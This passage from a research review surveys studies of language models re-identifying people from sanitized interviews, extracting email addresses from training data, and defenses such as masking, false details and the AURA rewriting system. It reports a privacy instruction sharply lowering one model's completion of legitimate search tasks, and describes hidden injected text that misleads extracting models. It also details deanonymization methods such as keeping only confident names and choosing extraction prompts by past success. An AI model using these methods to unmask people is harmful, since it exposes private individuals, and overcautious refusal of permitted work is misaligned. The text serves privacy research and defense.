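3. Have GPT-5.4-mini write an interview about AI at work, based on those facts. It follows the style of Anthropic's interviews, has eight questions, and describes names and employers indirectly.
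4. Have two other models flag exposed identifiers and factual errors, and review the flagged interviews by hand. Remove all personal names, along with details such as the title of a book the speaker wrote.

Thirty people tried to distinguish 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

The attacking models can't have memorized the interviews, because the text is new, but they may well have trained on the web pages behind them.

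The success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on ordinary people. Journalists, filmmakers, company founders and professors make up just over half of the 822 people in the test, and everyone in it had chosen to discuss themselves in public. GPT-5.4-mini was also instructed to include as many of the facts as it naturally could, which probably made the interviews more revealing than real ones. When Wen and Li attacked all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and kept only matches that recurred across repeated runs, they found 43 such matches, or 3.4%.

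### What models identified without searching

Wen and Li compared 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Eleven could search the web, and four of those models also ran without search. Models with search could make up to ten searches per interview, reading the results before searching again. The software removed results from r/IAmA but not copies of the posts on other sites.

The prompt asked the model to identify the interviewee. A reply counted as correct if any name in it matched, and some models gave several names. DeepSeek-V4 Flash averaged about 2.5 per interview. The matching was also lenient, using Jaro–Winkler similarity with a threshold of 0.80. This measure counts letters that two names share in roughly the same positions and adds a bonus for identical openings. By the standard formula, "Nora Visser" scores 0.83 against "Nora Feldt", so a wrong person with the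 right first name could count as correct. This may have inflated the results slightly.

Without search, three models with public weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 people. The models must have learned about these people in training and recognized them from an indirect description. In Ochs and Habernal's test on Czech court notices, a model restored almost no names. The results differ mainly because the people in *AgentDoxx* have public careers.

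GPT-4.1 Mini, the only proprietary model in this part of the test, identified just 2.8% without search. It is also older than the other three models and does not reason before answering, so its low score is not evidence that proprietary models retain less about people than open ones do.

### What web search added

Web search improved the results of all four models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash each gained at least 19 percentage points, reaching between 47% and 48.3%. On a smaller and easier set of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 11.2% to 42.0%.

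Search also led the models to give names with high confidence more often. Kimi K3 did so for 39.4% of interviews with search and 12.3% without, and GLM-5.3 Flash for 35.2% and 5.6%. More than 90% of these names were correct in both conditions. For DeepSeek-V4 Flash, however, 99% of the names it gave with "very high" confidence were correct with search, but only 55% without.

Across the six strongest search-enabled configurations, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, but 89% to 97% of the confident ones were. An attacker who doesn't know the right answers could therefore get a fairly reliable list by keeping only the confident names.

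When the subject's name appeared in a search result, the model identified the subject 91.2% of the time. The rate was over 88% for every search-enabled configuration except Llama 4 Maverick, at 80.2%. The name appeared in search results for at most 53.3% of interviews, so Wen and Li conclude that finding the right page is the main obstacle.

However, a model sometimes finds the right page because it has already guessed the name. Wen and Li checked whether each model had searched for the name before seeing it in a result. Kimi K3 had done so for 22.4% of all interviews, and it first saw the name in a result for another 19.1%. When they reran both groups without search, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the people in the first group and 25% in the second. GLM-5.3 Flash showed almost the same pattern. These two models often used search to confirm a guess that came from training. The two Gemini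 models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting relied much more on search, discovering a name online three to five times as often as they confirmed one.

### Open models, newer models and reasoning effort

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash did about as well as the best proprietary models. The top five configurations, which also included Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored within 1.3 points of one another. With 822 interviews, that gap is too small to rank them.

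A model's age seems to matter more than whether its weights are public. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and GPT-4.1 Mini, a proprietary one, came out in April 2025 and each identified about 42% of the people in the easier set. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 86.0% with its reasoning turned off, so its advantage over GPT-4.1 Mini doesn't come only from longer reasoning. It may come from size, training data or better use of search.

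*AgentDoxx* can't show the effect of model size because it doesn't include two sizes of model from the same generation. It does compare two levels of reasoning effort within the same model, and this comparison shows that success can change substantially while size stays fixed. Raising the effort increased GPT-5 Mini's success from 24.8% to 38.7% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 38.9% to 48.1%. Both gains are well beyond chance. With more effort, the models searched for specific names more often and found the subject more often.

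### Masking, and what "at least one attacker" means

Wen and Li tested defenses on 143 interviews, using 12 of the configurations. They sampled only interviews that at least one of the 12 had already identified, so success rates are much higher than for the full set. The table shows the percentage of people each configuration identified. "Masked" means masked with Presidio.

| Configuration | Unchanged | Masked | Masked and paraphrased | False details |
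| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2 | 85.3 | 65.0 | 56.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2 | 79.0 | 64.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2 | 81.1 | 62.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5 | 81.8 | 65.7 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 95.1 | 79.0 | 65.0 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 90.2 | 83.9 | 65.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 86.0 | 69.2 | 46.9 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 84.6 | 68.5 | 47.6 | 39.9 |
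| GPT-5 Mini, minimal effort | 61.5 | 49.0 | 25.2 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7 | 35.0 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no search | 11.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, partly because the interviews had already lost their most obvious identifiers. People in these texts are usually identifiable from a combination of ordinary phrases, such as a role, a type of project and a period of time. Masking lowered Kimi K3's success by about an eighth. If it had the same effect on all 822 interviews, Kimi K3 would identify roughly 42% of the people instead of 48%.

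Wen and Li report that at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the masked interviews. This combined rate is normally higher than any single model's success rate. For example, if one model identifies the first five people in a group of ten and another identifies the fourth to the eighth, each succeeds half the time, but together they identify eight people. In the full set, the best configuration identified 48.3% of the people, while at least one configuration identified 61.6%. The combined rate is useful to someone deciding whether to publish a text, because anyone might attack it with any model. However, it overstates what an attacker with one model can do, and it can only rise as researchers add more models.

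The combined rate of 85.3% is odd because Kimi K3 alone scored exactly the same. The two rates can match only if Kimi K3 identified every person that any of the other 11 configurations did, which is possible but unlikely. With false details, for example, the combined rate was 69.2% and the best single rate was 56.6%. The published 85.3% may be the best single attacker's rate, in which case the true combined rate is higher.

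Replacing facts about the person with plausible false ones hid identities better than masking, while changing only 0.85% of the characters. A language model made the replacements, which cut the average success rate of identification from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some of the reasoning models noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person. The method also makes the interviews inaccurate, which is a serious drawback for research data.

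Wen and Li also used records of the attackers' searches to train a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to find revealing phrases. Redacting those phrases lowered the attackers' average success rate to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% for masking. But it removed about six times as much text as masking, so better targeting may not explain the whole improvement.

### Refusing to name someone

In another test, Wen and Li left the interviews unchanged but added an instruction not to identify anyone. Average success fell to 21.6%, lower than with any of the changes to the text. The next table shows the results, in percent, for the search-enabled configurations. "Found" means the subject's real name appeared in the search results, whether or not the model reported it.

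| Configuration | Named anyone | Named the right person | Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 2.1 | 2.1 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 | 0.0 | 62 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.0 | 24.5 | 31 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 35.7 | 11.2 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.3 | 50.3 | 67 |
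| GPT-5 Mini, minimal effort | 92.3 | 58.0 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.4 | 38.5 | 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2 | 47.6 | 57 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored zero with the instruction, though without it they had identified 96.5% and 95.1% of the same people. With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro still found the right name online for 62% of the interviews, but it reported only four names, all of them wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra reported no names and found the subject much less often, so the instruction seems to have changed how it searched as well as what it reported.

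A model that declines to give a name does not always protect the person either. In 58% of the replies that withheld a name, the model still described the subject, often with an occupation, an employer and a field of research, and a reader could put that description into a search engine.

This test alone would rank Llama 4 Maverick far above GPT-5.6 Terra as an attacker, but Terra ranked higher without the instruction. Older and weaker models mostly ignored the instruction, while most of the stronger ones followed it at least some of the time. Tests in which some models refuse can therefore hide or even reverse a relationship between capability and success.

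Ko and colleagues found a similar gap between ability and behaviour. They gave models 60 pairs of small tables. In each pair, one table had no names, and exactly one person appeared in both. GPT-5 linked that person's two records in 13% of cases when asked only to analyse the data, and in 85% when asked to find the person. A privacy instruction reduced the 85% to zero, and reduced Claude 4.5's rate from 92% to 7%.

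The instruction also interfered with legitimate work. In a version of the task where the user names a person to look for, it lowered GPT-5's completion score from 0.87 to 0.82 and Claude's from 0.99 to 0.45.

### Matching accounts at scale

An attacker may also want to connect thousands of pseudonymous accounts to known people. Lermen and colleagues tested this with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match the accounts to the profiles. Language models summarized each person, an embedding search found the 100 most similar accounts, and other models chose the best match and rated their confidence in it.

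With 1,000 candidate accounts, the system correctly matched 68% of the people while keeping 90% of its proposed matches correct. With 89,000 candidates, it matched 55%. An older statistical method that compared lists of skills, employers and cities matched 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on how much people reveal. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across different film forums using only their opinions about films. The system matched 8.5% of users at the same precision, but 48.1% of those who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places. These attacks relied mainly on what people wrote about, not on their writing style. The LinkedIn test is easier than most real cases because its users had made no effort to stay anonymous and every one had a match to find.

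Lermen and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn. They argue that memorization can't fully explain the results, since more reasoning effort improved them. On the LinkedIn task, more effort helped only when they required 99% of matches to be correct. At 90%, low and high effort did equally well.

### Defending text against a search agent

The adversarial anonymization that Staab and colleagues developed removes clues to a fixed list of attributes, such as age and occupation. A search agent can also use details that no such list includes, such as an unusual laboratory method. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization against Agentic Re-identification*, extended the approach in a system called AURA:

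1. A model with web search reads the original text and adds to the list any other kinds of detail that could identify this particular person.
2. Adversarial anonymization, with its alternating attacks and rewrites, runs on the longer list for up to five rounds. Comparing the result with the original shows which phrases need to change.
3. A model writes four sets of replacements for those phrases and leaves everything else alone.
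4. Other models check each version for remaining clues and lost content. AURA picks the version that reveals least, and considers lost content only to break ties.

They tested it on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, each of which a search agent had already linked to a person or a small group. The table shows how many of the 53 each attacker identified after each treatment. The last column shows the share of information that survived, measured over 4,758 pairs of facts. Each pair links something about the interviewee's background to something they said. DP-MLM is a differentially private rewriting method that replaces words one at a time.

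| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6 |
| One simple request to anonymize | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3 |
| AURA with GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0 |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3 |

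AURA gave much better protection than masking and kept far more information than strong noise. The custom list from the first step appears to provide most of the protection. When AURA with GPT-4.1 used only the standard eight attributes, it allowed 8, 14 and 10 identifications, about the same as adversarial anonymization.

The improvement over adversarial anonymization is less certain against GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the three attackers. The difference between 7 and 12 identifications out of 53 is only about 1.3 standard errors, assuming independent samples. Seven out of 53 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 25%.

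GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, identified 40 people from the masked interviews, while GPT-5.1 identified only 26. This suggests that a newer, smaller model can be better at identifying people than an older, larger one. But GPT-5.4-mini would have had an advantage if it helped select the 53 interviews, as it did in Wen and Li's similar search of the same collection.

Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and don't claim that AURA would withstand future models. All three attackers are older than the best ones in *AgentDoxx*. AURA's first step also creates a privacy risk, because a model searches the web for details from the unprotected interview. A data holder can run the rewriting models locally, but the search queries still go to an outside company.

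## Separating model size from other causes

A larger model may recover more personal data because it has memorized more text, draws better inferences or follows the prompt more reliably. If it is also newer, its training data may end later, it may reason longer before answering, and its developer may have trained it to refuse more often. Refusals lower the measured recovery rate, while the other differences mostly raise it.

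A simplified formula combines these causes. Suppose a model refuses a share r of requests and follows the prompt properly in a share f of the rest. It then recalls the missing detail from training with probability m, and otherwise infers or guesses it with probability c. Measured success is

R = (1 − r) · f · [m + (1 − m) · c]

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
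| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses (r) | 2% | 20% |
| Follows the prompt (f) | 85% | 98% |
| Recalls the detail (m) | 5% | 25% |
| Infers or guesses it (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Measured success (R) | 44% | 49% |
| Success if neither refused | 45% | 61% |

The two models infer equally well, and the five-point gap arises because the larger one recalls five times as much. Without separating recall from inference, the gap looks like a slight improvement in inference.

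### Memorization

The standard evidence that larger models memorize more comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They prompted four sizes of GPT-Neo, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, with the beginnings of texts from the models' training data. They counted a text as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in size raised the memorized share by 19 percentage points, so doubling the size added about six.

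That sample deliberately included many texts that occur hundreds of times in the training data, and models memorize repeated text far more often. In a random sample with 950-token prompts, the share rose only from 4% for the smallest model to 7% for the largest.

To check that the larger models were not just better at predicting text, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the texts correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Comparing two models of similar ability, only one of which was trained on the original texts, would also isolate memorization in tests on sanitized text.

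Models also reproduced more memorized text when given longer prompts. The largest model completed 33% of the texts from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. Masking leaves long stretches of the original wording intact, while word-level noise breaks up nearly all of them, so memorization probably helps an attacker more against masking than against noise.

Size predicts memorization much less well across model families than within them. Meta's OPT models were trained on deduplicated data that partly overlapped with GPT-Neo's. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorized less of GPT-Neo's training data than the smallest GPT-Neo had. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, found the same pattern in 20 newer and older models of up to 32 billion parameters. Memorization rose steadily with size within each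 of six families, but rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. OLMo 3 memorized a smaller share of its training text than its predecessor, OLMo 2, did at the same sizes, which Chen, Han and Miyao attribute to OLMo 3's larger training corpus.

The increase may not be smooth at larger sizes either. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models further on 200 documents. After six passes, models of 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the documents on average, while two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had memorized 47% and 67%. A 405-billion-parameter model learned the documents more slowly than a 70-billion-parameter one, probably because the researchers used the same training settings for every size.

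Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) separated model size from training data in *On the Privacy of LLMs* by testing four Pythia models that had trained on the same data in the same order. They sent each model 5,000 blank email headers and counted the distinct addresses in its replies that also occurred in the Enron emails it had trained on. The average count per run was 1 at 70 million parameters, 6 at 160 million, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. Repetition also mattered. Across all the models and prompts they tested, the attacks recovered 0.2% of the addresses that occur once in the training data and 26.9% of those that occur at least 50 times.

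In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled the training data by training models of 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch and inserting texts, including artificial biographies. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Success on texts that appeared zero times measures how well a model can guess, so any higher success on the others must come from memorization. The larger model memorized more at every level of repetition. The same number of copies led to less memorization when the training corpus was five times as large.

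The result also depended on how much the attacker already knew. When the prompt contained most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus supplied the missing detail almost every time if that corpus contained 16 copies of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. Masked text resembles the first case because it usually leaves most of a person's story in place.

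All of these experiments used base models, which their developers had not tuned to follow instructions. Such tuning seems to hide memorized text more than erase it. *Memorization* (2025), a study of whole books, found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost none of the text that the base model could, but that further fine-tuning made it reproduce some of the books again.

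*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect of prompt length in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Placing an unrelated or loosely related document before the prompt hid some weakly memorized passages and exposed a few others, but strongly memorized ones stayed exposed. However, the study counted a 32-token passage as exposed if the model gave it a probability above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million, a threshold so low that someone reading ordinary replies would never see many of these passages. It also did not compare different sizes of the same model, so estimates of how memorization grows with size in the chatbots attackers use are still largely extrapolated from base models.

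### Asking for contact details without a sanitized text

An attack that supplies no sanitized text should measure memorization more directly, since the model has no document to draw on. In *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning*, Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2025) gave four commercial models the real contact details of a few people in one profession and asked for another person's. In 48.9% of 8,000 queries, the reply contained a name and an email address or phone number that the researchers found together on a public web page. The name, email address and phone number all matched in only 14.8% of queries.

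GPT-4o succeeded in 65.6% of queries, GPT-4 in 49.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 45.5% and GPT-3.5 in 35.5%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the models' size and the length of text they can process, but the developers have not published the sizes. The prompt mattered about as much as the model. In the test on accountants, choosing the prompt's examples at random instead of by past success lowered the success rate from 65.0% to 35.6% for GPT-4o and from 32.8% to 4.4% for GPT-3.5.

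They also tested open models on a second task, where the attacker knows a person's name and wants their email address. The next table shows the percentage of addresses each model got right for people in the Enron emails who worked at other organizations. The three groups of rows come from different earlier studies, so comparisons are fairest within a group.

| Model | Name only | Name and email domain | Name, domain and description |
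| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.4 | 19.6 | 32.7 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.8 | 28.9 | 54.3 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.8 | 30.4 | 55.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.0 | 32.9 | 62.9 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 2.2 | 34.2 | 61.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1 | 19.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 | 32.4 | 65.6 |

With all the extra information, success rose steeply between the two smallest GPT-Neo models and then hardly rose at all. GPT-NeoX, which is more than three times as large as GPT-J, did slightly worse, and GPT-4 only matched GPT-3.5.

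Much of this success probably doesn't come from memorization. Given only a name, every model failed almost completely, even though the open models had trained on these emails. When a prompt included the domain, which is half of the answer, it also included other people's addresses at that domain, so a model could copy their pattern, such as first name, dot, surname. GPT-3.5 also wrote the descriptions, so the smaller models' scores partly reflect information GPT-3.5 had learned. Comparing the models with a short program that applies each organization's most common address pattern would show how much of their success memorization might explain.

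Counting every string that looks like an email address as a success can exaggerate memorization far more. When Makhlouf and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B with prompts from an earlier study, the model produced an average of 1,632 distinct strings of this kind per run, of which only 27 were in the Enron data. Some of the others may be real addresses from elsewhere, but such a count mostly measures how well the model makes up plausible addresses.

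### Inference and lucky guesses

Larger models should also recover more personal data because they are better at inference. The clearest way to isolate this effect is to use texts about people the model can't have read about. When Makhlouf and colleagues had ten models infer personal attributes from 525 synthetic examples, the larger model did better within the Llama 2 and Qwen 3 families. Across families, larger models didn't always do better. Llama 2 13B did worse than several smaller models, and Gemma 4 12B beat Qwen 3 14B. Newer models had generally been trained on more text, but they also differed in design and training method, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these helped.

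Even on unfamiliar texts, some correct answers are lucky guesses, like "Prague" for a masked Czech city. Researchers can measure how often guessing succeeds by asking the model for the same type of detail without the document, or by always giving the most common answer from a separate sample. If a model identifies 40% of cities with the document and always giving the most common city is right 25% of the time, the document accounts for 15 percentage points. Larger models may also be better at predicting which answers are common, so a test should apply the same baseline to every model size.

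### Reading and following the prompt

A model can fail to recover personal data because it misreads the text or ignores the instruction. Researchers can check for this by giving it a task in the same format, but with the answer stated in the text.

In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to extract eight kinds of openly stated detail, such as names, email addresses and work experience, from personal web pages and court cases. On 100 synthetic profiles, GPT-4 found every email address and 98% of phone numbers. Vicuna 7B, a small open chat model, found 65% of email addresses and 95% of phone numbers.

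Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more successful, but the gap depends on the type of personal data. The difference of 35 addresses is far too large to be chance, while the difference of three phone numbers in 100 could easily be. GPT-4 had also written the profiles, which may have made them easier for it to read. GPT-4 and Vicuna also differ in much more than size.

A model that misses a third of the email addresses in its prompt will do badly at reconstruction for reasons unrelated to privacy, so its low score would be weak evidence about what it has memorized or could infer. This problem should shrink as models improve, because GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score on simple details. Differences in basic reading ability probably explain little of the variation in reconstruction among current models, except very small ones.

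A model's ability to follow instructions does not always help an attacker. Liu and colleagues protected profiles by adding text that visitors couldn't see but that instructed a model to give a false answer. The defense also worked against strong models.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than a large change in model size. Makhlouf and colleagues got 263 real addresses per run from Pythia 1.4B with blank email headers, but only 18 with unfinished sentences that led up to contact details, such as "please send an email to". Increasing the model's size from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters tripled the count for blank headers. Blank headers probably work well because they resemble the start of the emails in these models' training data. An instruction-tuned model might do better with a direct request, in which case testing both kinds of model with the same prompt would favour one over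 the other.

### Training cutoff

A later training cutoff usually favours the newer model. Its training data may cover events and people that the older model's data could not, and may include test data such as SynthPAI, which has been public since 2024.

Comparing the two models on texts from different periods can show whether the newer model benefits from its later training cutoff. If it leads by 20 points on texts written between the two cutoffs and by 5 points on texts written after both, the later cutoff probably explains the 15-point difference. Using only the later texts removes this advantage, provided that neither model can search the web and the texts are not about public figures.

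Two models with the same cutoff can still be trained on a text at different points in training. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of its training showed no memorization of them at the end. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout. A developer who saves certain sources for the end of training could therefore produce a model that recalls them unusually well for its size.

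### Reasoning effort and refusal

More reasoning usually raises success and can do so without a change in model size, as it did for GPT-5 Mini on *AgentDoxx*'s interviews. Running each model at several reasoning settings isolates this effect. Comparisons at default settings don't separate it from the effect of size, because "medium" effort may produce far more text in one model than in another. A fairer comparison would limit every model to the same number of reasoning tokens or plot success against cost.

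Reasoning can also make a model less likely to disclose what it has inferred. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) tested how 13 models handle a user's personal data. It found that a larger reasoning budget made final answers more private but put more personal data into the reasoning. An attacker who can read the reasoning may find a name that is missing from the answer, so researchers need to state whether they scored the answer or the reasoning.

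Refusals can make the most capable model look like the safest. Scoring only the requests a model answered does not fully correct for this, because the model may refuse the easiest cases, where the person is most recognizable. The larger model in the invented example succeeded on 49% of all requests and refused 20%, so it would have succeeded on between 49% and 69% if it had answered them all. If that range overlaps with the smaller model's, the test does not show which model is more capable.

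Both numbers are useful because success on all requests describes the risk from this model with this prompt, while the upper end of the range applies to an attacker who finds a wording that the model accepts.

### A test that could isolate size

A sound experiment would combine these controls:

1. Use at least three sizes from one family, with the same training data, cutoff and instruction tuning. With only two sizes, one odd model, such as Llama 2 13B, could reverse the result.
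2. Pay volunteers to write about their own lives after the cutoff, and keep the originals offline. Sanitize each text once and give every model the same copy, without web search.
3. Write several prompts in advance and use all of them with every model, at fixed levels of reasoning effort.
4. Record refusals and unusable replies separately from wrong answers.
5. Subtract the success rate of the most common answer for each type of detail.
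6. Compare the models text by text, and treat each text as one observation, since the details within it are related.

To measure the effect of size on memorization as well as on recovery from unseen texts, researchers would need to train the models themselves and include a random half of the original texts in the training data, as Wei and colleagues did with biographies. Suppose the smaller model recovers 45% of details from unseen texts and 48% from texts it trained on, while the larger one recovers 55% and 65%. The larger model then recovers 10 percentage points more from unseen texts. Memorization adds 3 points for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, which increases the larger model's advantage by another 7 points on texts both trained on.

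The number of texts depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Let the two models' true success rates be p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, independent samples require

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 70% and 75%, this is 7.84 × 0.3975/0.0025, or about 1,250 texts per model.

If both models work on the same texts, the required number depends on how often exactly one of them succeeds. Let d be the share of texts where that happens. The formula becomes

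n = 7.84 · [d − (p₂ − p₁)²] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Texts where exactly one model succeeds | Texts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 40% (successes unrelated) | 1,250 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 310 |

Wang found that the paired error is usually close to the error of one model's score. This corresponds to the middle row, so pairing would roughly halve the number of passages needed. Pang and colleagues' 284 passages would have been enough only if the models had disagreed on at most about 9% of them.

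Testing more texts can't make up for using too few prompts. Suppose the gap between two models varies from one prompt to another with a standard deviation of 5 points. With five prompts, this variation alone gives the average gap a standard error of 5/√5, or 2.2 points. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power requires a total standard error of at most 5/2.8, or 1.8 points, so no number of texts would be enough. With 20 prompts, the error from prompt variation falls to 1.1 points.

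Averaging results over prompts shows how the models compare under typical wording, but a determined attacker would look for the wording that works best with each model. To estimate that risk, researchers could choose the best prompt for each model on one set of texts and test it on another, giving every model the same number of attempts.
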